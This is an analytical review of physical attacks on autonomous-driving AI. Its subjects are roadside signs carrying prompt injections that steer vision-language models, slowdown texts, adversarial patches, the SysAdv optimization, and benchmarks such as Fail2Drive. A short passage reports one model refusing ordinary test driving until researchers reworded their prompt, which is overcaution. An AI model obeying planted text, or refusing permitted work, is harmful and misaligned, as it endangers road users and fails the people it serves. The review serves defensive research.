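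The effect on GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance. The evidence is much weaker for InternVL2.5 on the driving photographs. It chose the attacker's action in a third of them even with no sign present, an error rate that would make it a poor driver without any attack. The paper's margins of error for the figures with and without a sign, about 15 percentage points each, also overlap.

GPT-4o may be more vulnerable because it recognizes text better, which is how Burbano and colleagues explain the difference. A model that cannot read a sign cannot follow it. In one scene with pedestrians on a crosswalk, GPT-4o chose to brake. After the researchers added a sign, it chose to turn left, although other parts of its reasoning still covered the pedestrians, vehicles and signals. In another example, the model followed the false sign instead of a genuine stop sign in the same image.

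### Wording, color and language

Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than appearance, but their figures support this only for some tasks. They compared signs with optimized colors but a weaker phrase, signs with phrases from the list in plain colors such as black and white, and signs with both optimized. Against GPT-4o, these signs succeeded 0, 87 and 92 percent of the time in the police-car search, where wording clearly mattered most. In the landing task, they succeeded 6, 26 and 73 percent of the time, so optimizing the colors as well nearly tripled the success rate.

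For driving, the researchers ran this comparison only for attacks meant to make the car proceed, and the rates were 58, 66 and 84 percent. The 58 percent figure comes from phrases picked at random from the attacker's own list, which were all plausible commands already, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a sign with unrelated text. The study also has no blank sign for comparison, because the drives and photographs without an attack had no sign at all.

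Changing only a sign's colors can change the result in the same scene. GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians when a sign had one color scheme but proceeded when the same text appeared in another. Testing one sign in one color scheme could easily make an unsafe agent look safe.

The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Bystanders who read only English might not recognize such a sign as a command. The paper shows one successful example for each language and gives no success rates, so they don't show whether translation weakens the effect. A simulated rain filter made little consistent difference, but the researchers applied it only to the drone images.

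### A robot car and a simulated drone

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues placed a small robot car behind a second one, so the correct command was to stop. They printed the optimized signs on paper and put them on the second car or to one side. GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as an indication that it was safe to proceed.

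UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes the robot driving autonomously in the corridors of a university building. However, the success rates in the table appear to come from photographs taken with the car in different positions and lighting. These rates measure the commands the model gave, and the paper gives no count of collisions.

The clearest closed-loop result comes from a drone test in AirSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft. The drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and landing on one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

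A car approaching a sign makes many decisions, whereas choosing a roof is close to a single one. Suppose a model answers twice a second and each answer has a 0.82 probability of being wrong. If the answers were independent, the chance of four wrong ones in a row would be 0.45. But successive images look alike, so the errors would probably cluster, making a sustained wrong action more likely. A correct answer could also come in time to brake, and only a closed-loop test would show how often that happens.

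### Other tests of misleading text

A sign can also do harm by delaying a model's decision without changing it. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for text that makes a model reason at great length before answering. They added four such texts to 3,000 road photographs and asked three models, Kimi-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, for a one-sentence driving decision. Every text slowed the answers, by a factor of up to 6.96. Printed versions in front of a real camera slowed them by a factor of up to 4.74.

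If a model normally takes half a second to respond, a factor of 6.96 raises that to about 3.5 seconds. At 10 meters per second, the car would travel 35 meters instead of 5 before the model answered. Han and colleagues measured only the response time to questions about images, and the effect on a vehicle would depend on its design. A dual-system agent might keep following the model's last guidance, and a developer could set a time limit after which the car ignores the model.

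CHAI's attacker has to know the agent's prompt, but such attacks may not require this knowledge. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither the question put to the model nor the model's internals. Across ten models, the attacker's signs succeeded in 70 to 98 percent of cases on question answering, planning and navigation tasks in simulated indoor and city environments. On a ground robot with a camera, the rate was above 80 percent. The paper defines success by the model's output, and the robot was not a car in traffic.

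The closed-loop driving tests come from related work. *ICR-Drive* (2026) alters the instruction that a driving model receives through its intended text input, then lets the model drive in simulation, where a misunderstanding can build up into a route failure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested SimLingo in closed loop with optimized patches. Neither study put a written command on a roadside sign. A closed-loop test with such a sign would be simple to build in CARLA, since the text can be added as a texture.

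### Why a car cannot ignore all text

Hiding all text from the model would stop these attacks, but a car has to obey some signs. A temporary road-work sign, for example, may close a lane or send traffic along a detour. It is missing from the map, may have gone up that morning, and is sometimes held by a worker, but a false sign can have all the same features.

Burbano and colleagues argue that an agent should judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the agent's situation and task, rather than require proof of who issued it. Requiring proof works if the trusted people are known in advance, as with a smart speaker that obeys only the members of a household. On a public street, however, the person directing traffic may be a construction worker the car has never encountered.

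This test would rule out an instruction to drive into pedestrians. It is less useful against a false instruction to stop or to take the next turn, because either action could be reasonable. A false instruction to stop is especially hard to reject, since most safety checks treat stopping as the cautious choice.

### Defenses and their results

Burbano and colleagues propose text filters, additional training and mathematically provable protection, but tested none of them. *ReasonBreak* (2026) notes that defenses for driving models of this type remain largely unexplored. Its defense corrects spelling and formatting in the text prompt, which reduces the success of attacks on the prompt but does not affect words in the camera image.

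The measured results therefore come mostly from general images. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested simple defenses on three recent models. Without a defense, attacks succeeded in 47 percent of cases against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The defenses included telling the model to treat the image as data, heavily compressing or blurring the image, and extracting the text first in a separate step. None brought the rate close to zero on all three models, even though the attacks had not been adapted to the defenses.

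*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) describes a more elaborate method that edits the image. The method locates the text most likely to influence the answer, replaces it with one unrelated text and then another, and checks whether the model gives the same answer both times. Across four models, the paper reports a recovery rate of 67.9 to 75.0 percent (presumably the share of misled answers that the method corrects) and a harm rate of 0.5 to 1.1 percent (presumably the share of correct answers that it makes wrong).

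The low harm rate may not carry over to driving. If the question is what the car should do next, the most influential text in the image may well be a genuine detour sign, which the method would replace. *Dyslexify* (2025) could also make an agent worse at reading real signs, because it suppresses the parts of the image model CLIP that respond to text.

A driving system can also check the model's decision against independent information. The driver-assistance company Mobileye told Ismail that its cars combine several AI models with safety rules and a crowdsourced map. If a sign appears new and other vehicles have not followed it, the system gives it less weight. One part of the system proposes a path, another checks it, and a third supplies an alternative if the path fails the check. Mobileye offered no results from testing these checks against written signs.

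Such a check should work best against commands that lead to a collision, because radar and lidar can detect an obstacle regardless of what is written on a sign. They cannot be used to determine whether a detour is genuine. The behavior of other vehicles could help with that, but not when a car is the first to reach a new road-work sign or passes while an attacker briefly holds up a placard.

### The models tested and the cars on the road

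Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI on two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, but not on a model trained for driving. They expect such training to leave models vulnerable unless it specifically covers attacks. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but the results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that newer models still follow text in images.

No production car is publicly known to depend on a vision-language model alone. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail in February 2026 that such models had not yet controlled a production car's behavior on their own. Ling and colleagues write that the models are too slow for safety-critical control and mostly describe or explain scenes. Both statements are about the industry in general, and neither rules out a car in which a vision-language model influences some decisions.

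In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla through software agents running on a laptop. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused to drive it in an empty parking lot until the researchers reframed the task and repeatedly revised their prompt.

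## From a misread image to a wrong driving action

When a model mistakes a picture on a billboard for a stop sign, the error is a model-level effect. The system-level effect is the car stopping, which happens only if the error gets through the rest of the driving agent. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced such errors across 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. They stress that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm, because later stages can suppress or prolong the error.

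The path from a misread image to a wrong driving action is easiest to follow in a modular agent. Suppose such an agent is driving at 10 meters per second toward a billboard that shows a stop sign, and its camera takes 20 images per second.

### Confidence threshold and object class

For each image, the detector produces a list of candidate objects, each with a box, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a probability for every object class. The agent discards candidates whose confidence is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the agent detect real signs from further away but also admits more false ones. The threshold offers little protection against a clear photograph of a stop sign, because the photograph has the features that the detector learned from real signs.

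Many agents also discard classes that don't matter for driving. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) added optimized noise to camera images from CARLA, which made two detectors produce many false detections. When they used the same noise pattern for every image, most of the false detections were birds for YOLOv3 and chairs for YOLOv4. A driving system that mainly tracks vehicles would often filter these out. It cannot filter out stop signs, so it would keep the one on the billboard.

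### Tracking over several images

A tracker links detections of the same object across successive images. It commonly uses a Kalman filter, which uses each known object's past position and speed to predict where its box will be in the next image. The tracker then matches new detections to these predictions. It may drop a false detection that jumps around the image, because that detection matches no prediction. But a billboard is fixed in place, so a picture on it moves through the images much as a real sign would.

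Trackers also wait before they accept or drop an object. Baidu's Apollo, for example, starts a track after *H* = 4 consecutive images with the object and deletes it after *R* = 6 consecutive images without it. If the detector reports the false sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the average number of images until a track starts is

*W* = (1 − *p*ᴴ) / (*p*ᴴ(1 − *p*))

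With *p* = 0.1, this is about 11,000 images, or more than nine minutes, so the car will be long past the billboard. With *p* = 0.5, it is 30 images, or 1.5 seconds, and with *p* = 0.9, only about five images. A tracker therefore removes almost all rare errors but hardly delays frequent ones.

Once a track exists, the tracker can make the error last longer. At *p* = 0.5, it takes 126 images on average to get the six misses in a row that end the track, so a detection that appears in only half the images becomes a continuous stop sign for about six seconds. Zhang and colleagues include in their analysis the general rule that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. In practice, successive images resemble each other, so both detections and misses come in longer runs than the formula assumes.

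A tracker also fails if there are enough false detections. In *Adversarial Tracking*, noise fitted to each image reduced four YOLOv3-based trackers' combined score for detecting and following objects from 53–56 percent to 15–17 percent. The study added the noise directly to the images, which a roadside object cannot do, and did not measure driving.

Waiting for several detections delays braking. At 20 images per second, four images span at least 0.15 seconds, during which the car travels 1.5 meters closer to a real stop sign. *RACF* (2026) describes a small physical car that brakes based on accumulated detections and an estimate of the sign's distance. In its tests, late braking counts as a failure even if the car eventually stops.

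### Planning, maps and other sensors

The planner receives the tracked sign and decides whether it requires a stop. In the survey's analysis of attacks on sign recognition, Zhang and colleagues write that a misread sign can lead to a traffic violation only if the agent has no map data that would correct the error.

Radar and lidar can help more against a false vehicle than against a false sign. If the camera detects a truck where lidar finds empty road, the mismatch suggests that the camera is wrong. If the camera detects a sign printed on a billboard, lidar detects a real panel there too, and the distance to the panel does not show whether the sign applies to traffic.

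Predicting how objects will move can make some of the agent's errors worse. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who creates a false vehicle by sending laser pulses to a car's lidar. Placing the false vehicle close enough to cause immediate hard braking is technically difficult. But if it appears further away and moves toward the car's path, the agent may predict a collision and brake anyway. Their survey uses expert judgment to trace how such errors lead to driving actions, and gives no probabilities. It also excludes end-to-end agents.

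*MirrorGuard* (2026) extends CARLA to test how Autoware responds to a false lidar object in closed loop. A mirror at a junction reflects the lidar's beams, so the lidar records the ego vehicle's reflection as an object beyond the mirror. Autoware brakes for this false object, and a following car can crash into the ego vehicle. *MirrorGuard* evaluates these tests by the outcome of the drive rather than the number of false lidar points.

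### Route rules, controller and vehicle motion

A route rule that overrides the planned direction can cancel a steering error, and the controller may smooth out a brief change in the plan. The car's inertia also limits the effect of short errors.

At 20 images per second, a brake command based on one image lasts 0.05 seconds. Braking at 6 meters per second squared for that long slows the car by only 0.3 meters per second. Stopping from 10 meters per second takes 1.7 seconds, or about 33 images. An end-to-end agent that decides separately for each image must therefore be misled in most of those images. In a modular agent with a stop rule, the error may only need to last long enough to create a track, after which the planner completes the stop.

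### Hidden stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often a misread image leads to a wrong driving action. The attacks they tested cover parts of a real stop sign with an optimized pattern so that the detector misses it, which is the opposite error from a phantom stop. Earlier papers had mostly reported the share of images in which the detector missed the sign, without checking whether a car would run it.

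The researchers chose three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four detectors. They printed full-size altered signs and filmed them on a real road from 45 to 4 meters away. They used these videos to calculate how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

They then drove a simulated car in LGSVL ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The car's software combined a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and conventional controllers. The simulator supplied correct stop-sign detections, and the researchers randomly deleted some according to the miss rates from the videos. If the detector had missed the sign in 60 percent of images in a distance band, for example, each detection in that band had a 60 percent chance of being deleted.

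The original attacks caused no stop-sign violations, although RP2 had succeeded in 71.2 percent of cases against YOLOv2. The table compares each attack's success rate with the share of images in which the detector missed an unaltered sign. That share is calculated from the study's detection rates and, like the attack success rates, averaged over the nine distance bands.

| Detector | Attack | Missed, unaltered sign | Missed, altered sign | Violations with altered sign |
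|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 26% | 41% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Much of the attack's apparent success therefore did not come from altering the sign. YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign from more than 20 meters away, but the attack got full credit for nearly every miss beyond that distance. Between 10 and 20 meters, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

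Most of the remaining misses happened at distances where they did not affect braking. A car that brakes from speed *v* with deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which was about 15 meters at 30 miles per hour in the main tests. Between 15 and 20 meters, YOLOv3 still detected the sign altered by SIB in 90.4 percent of images, so the tracker kept the sign until the car had to brake.

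The lack of violations depends on how hard the car can brake. In a later test at 35 miles per hour, Wang and colleagues compared decelerations of 6.0 and 3.4 meters per second squared, which give stopping distances of about 20 and 36 meters. With the harder braking, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations. With the gentler braking, it caused violations in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 percent with an older Autoware version's settings. These rates should be compared with the rates for an unaltered sign, because YOLOv5 detected even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of images at 35 to 40 meters.

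### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed how the patterns are optimized, in a method they call SysAdv. Earlier attacks were fitted to every apparent size of the sign equally, or to a range of sizes chosen without regard to the car. But a sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears in the image with a width of

*s* = *fL*/*D*

where *f* is the camera's focal length. A car approaching at constant speed spends far more time at distances where the sign looks small. The number of images in which it has width *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so a width of 25 pixels is 16 times as common as one of 100 pixels. SysAdv gives each size the corresponding weight.

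The optimization also ignores distances at which an error would not matter. Once the car is closer to the sign than its stopping distance, missing the sign has almost no effect on whether the car can stop in time. When the car is still too far away for the detector to find the sign, hiding the sign makes no difference. It therefore concentrates on the distances in between, which the researchers call the system-critical range.

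| Detector and attack | Missed in the critical range, original → SysAdv | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 33% → 85% | 0% → 100% | not included | not included |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 34% → 66% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | not included |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 27% → 57% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

Averaged over all distances, the share of misses rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but violations rose from none to about 70 percent on average. The timing of an error can matter more than its frequency. The 25 miles per hour result in the YOLOv5 row required an additional change to the optimization, because at that speed the car can stop within about 10 meters and the detector still found the sign at 10 to 15 meters.

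Wang and colleagues included only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. The gaps in the table therefore suggest that YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 sometimes detected even an unaltered sign too late. Yet the paper's summary of the original attacks lists zero violations at all three speeds, with and without an altered sign. The cases that remain in the later table are safer to cite.

Deleting detections at random may also understate the danger. Suppose a detector misses half the images in a band because glare hides the sign for one continuous stretch. On a real road, those consecutive misses could cause the tracker to delete the track. In the simulation, the same misses would be scattered, and the tracker would bridge most of the gaps.

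The lack of violations does not extend to every hidden object. When the researchers tested a T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47 percent of runs on average without SysAdv and in about 82 percent with it. They give no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so part of the 47 percent may come from detectors that find any pedestrian late.

The results are also weak evidence about billboards. With Apollo's settings, a false sign has to appear in four consecutive images to create a track, while an attack that hides a tracked sign has to suppress it in six. A tracker that is slow to drop objects helps the car avoid missing a real sign, but also makes it keep a false one for longer.

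### Patches that stopped three agents but could not steer two

In November 2025, Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University traced errors through complete driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard. The three agents they tested, TCP, NEAT and Rails, date from 2021 and 2022 and choose actions from camera images without lidar. TCP and NEAT predict a path that a controller follows, while the output they attacked in Rails is a direct control command.

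The researchers optimized one set of patches to stop the car and another to change its steering. TCP and NEAT give their path as points (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) relative to the car, which is at (0, 0). The stopping patch was chosen to minimize

Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ² + *y*ᵢ²)

This sum is smallest when every point lies on the car itself, so there is no point ahead for the controller to steer the car toward. For Rails, the optimization increased the predicted braking instead.

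On a straight road in Town 2, the stopping patches halted all three agents. With TCP, the researchers also compared four conditions, repeating the evaluation three times with the same result:

- no patch
- a patch of random noise
- a patch optimized without corrections for its appearance in the simulator
- a patch optimized with those corrections

Only the corrected patch stopped the car. The corrections varied the patch's brightness, contrast and color during optimization and blurred it to imitate a distant camera image. The noise patch failed, which suggests that a colorful square on the road was not enough to stop TCP. The uncorrected patch also failed, so testers who use a badly prepared patch could wrongly conclude that an agent is robust.

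The steering patches failed at first, so the researchers examined each stage. On the straight road, the patches made TCP's model aim to the left, but the car received no command to turn left. At a right-hand bend, they weakened the right turn that TCP and NEAT predicted, but the steering commands stayed close to normal. In both agents, a GPS-based rule can override the model's direction.

To confirm the cause, Wong and colleagues disabled the rule in TCP, and the patches then made the car leave its lane. Disabling the rule in NEAT did not have this effect, probably because the controller still suppressed the patches' influence. When they bypassed the models and supplied a constant false angle by hand, both cars left their lanes, but only when the rules were disabled. NEAT's controller therefore let a constant error through but not the change produced by the patch, which may have been too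 small or too brief.

This explains why it was easier to make the car stop than to steer it. The rules compare directions, so they are not triggered when the model predicts no movement. The researchers calculate that TCP's rule alone makes a steering attack impossible at 30 percent or more of the locations in Town 2. However, Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rules caused errors in ordinary driving.

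The study covers only two places in one simulated town. The attacker knew all the parameters of the vision model and could drive the agent past the chosen place beforehand to collect images. The patches were large (4 square meters for stopping, and two patches of 6 square meters for steering), and CARLA did not apply the scene's lighting to them. These limits make the experiment weak evidence of how often a patch on a real road would stop a car, though it is good evidence that rules and controllers can cancel a model's error.

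### Two pedestrians and a flower

Both studies discussed so far used attacks fitted to the model under test. For *Dynamic Deception* (February 2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues instead optimized a patch on YOLOv5 and tested it on SimLingo, the only agent they found that obeyed stop signs properly. They started with a photograph of a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in color and general shape, and altered it so that YOLOv5 would detect a stop sign. The altered photograph succeeded in 32.6 percent of YOLOv5 tests, compared with 0.7 percent for the original.

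The researchers ran the driving tests at an intersection in CARLA's Town 7 after removing its stop sign. Either one pedestrian wore the whole picture on a T-shirt, or two pedestrians each wore half of it, positioned so that the halves lined up in the ego vehicle's camera. The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times.

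A single pedestrian with the patch never stopped the car, whether standing or walking, and neither did two standing pedestrians. Two walking pedestrians stopped it in five of ten runs. The researchers suggest that walking kept the patch in view for longer and caused repeated slowdowns, so the car was already moving slowly when it reached the intersection.

The comparison runs weaken the evidence that the patch itself caused the effect. The table shows the results for two walking pedestrians, including how many times per run, on average, SimLingo reported a stop sign in its text output.

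| Picture on the T-shirts | Full stops in 10 runs | Stop-sign reports per run |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves of the optimized patch | 5 | 22.3 |
| Both halves of the unaltered flower | 3 | 23.0 |
| Left half, patch | 3 | 18.2 |
| Left half, flower | 3 | 17.1 |
| Right half, patch | 2 | 20.2 |
| Right half, flower | 2 | 19.8 |
| None | 1 | 13.0 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as unlikely as the observed one if the two conditions had the same stopping rate. That probability is about 0.65 for the patch against the flower (5 of 10 runs against 3 of 10) and about 0.14 for the patch against plain T-shirts (5 of 10 against 1 of 10). Neither is below the usual limit of 0.05, so these runs do not show that optimization increased stopping, or even that the patch stopped the car more often than plain T-shirts did.

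With half pictures, the patch and the flower produced the same number of stops on each side, so the patch's whole advantage was two extra stops in the runs with both halves. If the true rates were 50 and 30 percent, a study would need about a hundred runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The evidence for an effect of walking is stronger. The vehicle stopped in five of ten runs with walking pedestrians and in none of ten with standing ones. If walking had no effect, a difference at least this large would have a probability of about 0.03, before correcting for the study's many comparisons. Comparing two walking pedestrians with one gives the same probability. Ten runs without a stop are still compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 30 percent.

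Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues applied Fisher's test only to SimLingo's text reports, where they found significant differences between one pedestrian and two. They note that the odds ratio, which measures the size of a difference, becomes infinite when one condition has no stops. The test's p-value can still be calculated then. If the test counted each report as a separate observation, the text-report results are less certain than they appear, because reports from neighboring images in the same run are closely related.

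### Why testers need both measures

SimLingo's reports of stop signs did not predict its stops. Two standing pedestrians with the patch produced 25.8 reports per run, more than the 22.3 from the walking pair, but the car never made a full stop for them. SimLingo also reported a stop sign an average of six times per run when the intersection had no pedestrians and no sign, perhaps because it had learned to predict one there.

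A model-level result can also change with the task. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of altering images. Auto-PGD caused the largest errors in estimating the distance to the car ahead, averaging 34.45 meters when that car was within 20 meters, compared with 0.30 meters for random noise. But random noise did more harm to stop sign detection. YOLOv8 scored 70 percent on a standard accuracy measure under random noise and 95 percent under Auto-PGD.

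System-level results have a different weakness, because they combine the whole path into one outcome. For one object and one kind of wrong action, the chance that a misreading leads to that action is

*P*(action) = *P*(misread) × *P*(planned | misread) × *P*(carried out | planned)

Here "planned" means that the error changes the agent's intended path or speed, and "carried out" means that the car follows it. In the steering tests on TCP, the patches changed the model's prediction, but the GPS rule made the last factor zero. A tester who recorded only the car's path would have concluded that TCP was unaffected. Removing the rule later to fix an ordinary driving error would have exposed the weakness.

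The formula also leaves out stops with other causes, such as the stop in the runs with plain T-shirts. A tester can separate these cases by saving the detections, the planned path and the final command at every step. The tester then supplies a known error by hand at one stage, as Wong and colleagues did with the false steering angle. An end-to-end agent has fewer places to do this. A tester can compare SimLingo's text with its driving, but if the text mentions a stop sign just before the car brakes, the two may still have different causes.

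## Paired routes that isolate the effect of an object

The effect of a misleading object is the difference between how the car drives when the object is present and how it drives when the object is absent. Most CARLA benchmarks report a single score for each agent, which doesn't show that difference.

### Why an ordinary score is hard to interpret

CARLA comes with a limited set of scenarios and objects, and researchers commonly train agents on the same scenarios they later use to test them. An agent that gets past a construction site in the test has usually passed many in training, with the same warning sign and cones. It would earn the same score whether it had learned to steer around anything that blocks its lane or had only learned to change lanes when it detects that sign.

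A low score is ambiguous too. If an agent crashes beside a strange object, it might have crashed there anyway because of a sharp bend or heavy traffic.

Gerstenecker and colleagues at the University of Tübingen released *Fail2Drive* in April 2026 to address both problems. It tests agents on scenarios that standard CARLA does not contain and pairs each with a familiar one.

### One hundred pairs

The benchmark has 200 routes in CARLA's Town 13, arranged in 100 pairs. The two routes in each pair have the same location, road, starting positions and traffic settings. The familiar route has a standard CARLA scenario or none, and the altered route changes one element. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on the familiar route and a deer crosses at the same place on the altered one.

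The altered routes belong to 17 classes in four categories. The last column gives the average change in score from the familiar to the altered routes for the four strongest agents.

| Category | Correct response | What the altered routes contain | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Drive on as normal | A construction site beside the road; a construction site in the opposite lane; a printed image on an advertisement or bus stop; an object the car can pass within its lane; a crowd on the sidewalk | −4.4% |
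| Visual, longitudinal | Slow down or stop | A partly covered stop sign; a braking car without brake lights; an ordinary car that takes the right of way, instead of an emergency vehicle; an animal instead of a pedestrian; a pedestrian who steps out from behind an unfamiliar object | −7.2% |
| Visual, lateral | Steer around the obstacle | A parked car at an odd angle; a construction site with parts missing or replaced; an unfamiliar obstacle | −33.6% |
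| Behavior | Do something that the training data rarely shows | A pedestrian crossing at a construction site; pedestrians walking in the lane; a fully blocked road; a wall across the road | −53.6% |

The rules forbid training on the benchmark's routes, scenario definitions or added objects but allow general pretraining, so a vision-language model may well have been trained on photographs of deer.

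The familiar routes are better comparisons in some classes than in others. Replacing a pedestrian with a deer changes the obstacle's appearance but not the task. For a wall or a fully blocked road, the familiar route is an open road, so the fall in score reflects both the strangeness of the obstacle and the added difficulty of stopping and waiting. For a printed image, the familiar route has no image, a comparison that Weedman's billboard video lacked.

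Pairing also ensures only that the two drives start the same way. If the car brakes a little earlier on one route, it meets the surrounding traffic at different moments, and the drives diverge. Jia, Yang and colleagues say the driving score is known for its high variance, partly because of such randomness. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore ran every agent three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the simulator's random choices, and averaged the results.

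To check whether the altered routes could be driven at all, the researchers extended PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert planner that uses privileged information, to handle the new scenarios. It succeeded in 97.0 percent of runs on the familiar routes and 95.3 percent on the altered ones, or about 286 of 300, so nearly all the altered routes seem solvable. The small drop does not measure how well rule-based planners generalize, because the planner's rules cover these scenarios.

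### The harmonic mean and the generalization gap

*Fail2Drive* combines the driving score *DS* and the success rate *SR* into their harmonic mean:

*HM* = 2 × *DS* × *SR* / (*DS* + *SR*)

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower value than an ordinary average does. An agent with a driving score of 90 and a success rate of 10 has an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18.

The generalization gap is the relative fall between the familiar and the altered routes:

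gap = (*HM* familiar − *HM* altered) / *HM* familiar

On the familiar routes, SimLingo had a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3 percent, which have a harmonic mean of 2 × 82.6 × 79.3 / (82.6 + 79.3) = 80.9. On the altered routes, it had 71.7 and 55.0 percent, which have a harmonic mean of 62.2. The gap is the relative drop between the two means, (80.9 − 62.2) / 80.9, or 23.1 percent.

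### Results for seven agents

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested six agents that drive from sensor data and one, PlanT 2.0, that receives exact object positions from the simulator. Cells with an arrow show the result on the familiar routes, then the result on the altered ones.

| Agent | Input | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Fall in success rate | Harmonic mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
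| TCP | 1 camera | 24.7 → 24.5 | 39.1 → 31.4 | 19.7% | 30.3 → 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | 6 cameras | 47.5 → 44.0 | 36.3 → 27.6 | 24.0% | 41.2 → 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | 6 cameras | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0 → 46.0 | 11.5% | 52.5 → 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 6 cameras | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 56.7 | 19.8% | 72.4 → 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | 1 camera | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3 → 55.0 | 30.6% | 80.9 → 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 22.2% | 80.8 → 67.5 | 16.5% |
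| PlanT 2.0 | Privileged information | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0 → 58.0 | 31.8% | 86.4 → 64.8 | 25.0% |

The agents' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 percent in relative terms, and by about 15 percentage points in absolute terms. The average gap in the harmonic mean was 16.3 percent.

An agent can have a small gap and still drive poorly. TCP lost less than 1 percent of its driving score, but it started at only 24.7 points. At very low scores, the relative change is almost meaningless. For example, UniAD's harmonic mean in the lateral category rose by 84 percent on the altered routes, from about 7 to 13. The researchers therefore based their detailed analysis on the four agents that scored above 70 on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

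PlanT 2.0 is given the location of every object, yet it had the largest gap, so better perception alone would not have prevented its failures.

### Printed children and red lights

The class most similar to the stop sign on a billboard is ImageOnObject. An advertisement or bus stop has a picture of a walking child, in one of two sizes, or a red traffic light, and the car should keep driving.

Gerstenecker and colleagues published only a combined result for the robustness category, which also includes construction sites, harmless objects and crowds. Agents did best in this category, with harmonic means on its altered routes of 93.7 for TransFuser++, 86.8 for SimLingo, 82.9 for PlanT 2.0 and 82.3 for HiP-AD. The researchers conclude that avoiding overreaction is substantially easier for these agents than producing new behavior.

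However, a high score does not rule out phantom stops, because *Fail2Drive* uses Bench2Drive's success rate, which does not penalize a brief halt in front of the printed red light.

Speed can indicate effects that the score misses. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10 percent slower on average on the altered routes, while the other agents kept their speed. This slowdown adds about three seconds to a 219-meter route at 8 meters per second. The average doesn't show whether the cars slowed slightly on every route or stopped completely on a few. PlanT 2.0 has no camera, so its slowdown must have a cause other than recognizing a child or a red light in the pictures.

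The pictures of children are also a lenient test. A real child beside a bus stop would not always require a stop, so an agent could mistake the picture for a child and still be right to continue. The red light is a stricter test because an agent that mistook it for a working signal would have to stop.

### Stop signs under snow and stickers

In the ObscuredStop class, one of five coverings, such as snow or stickers, hides part of a real stop sign, so the agent may fail to stop. Three of the four agents did no worse than with the uncovered sign, but SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 percent of scenarios.

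According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, SimLingo still stopped, but the coverings on the signs made it stop further from the stop line, and CARLA penalized it for that. Someone reading only the infraction log would have thought that the agent no longer recognized the signs.

The two percentages would fit 1 and 6 infractions in 18 runs each, with three runs of each route in the six pairs. If the coverings had no effect, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.09 for a difference at least that large. The evidence is even weaker because runs on the same route resemble each other.

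The good results also need careful interpretation. PlanT 2.0 does not visually detect the sign, so covering it cannot affect the agent. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ might respond to something else at the junction, such as the word "STOP" painted on the road. The researchers removed one such marking from Town 13 so that others can test for this. A third version of each route, with no sign, would show whether an agent stops because of the sign or because it stops at junctions of that kind.

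### A wall with a picture of a road

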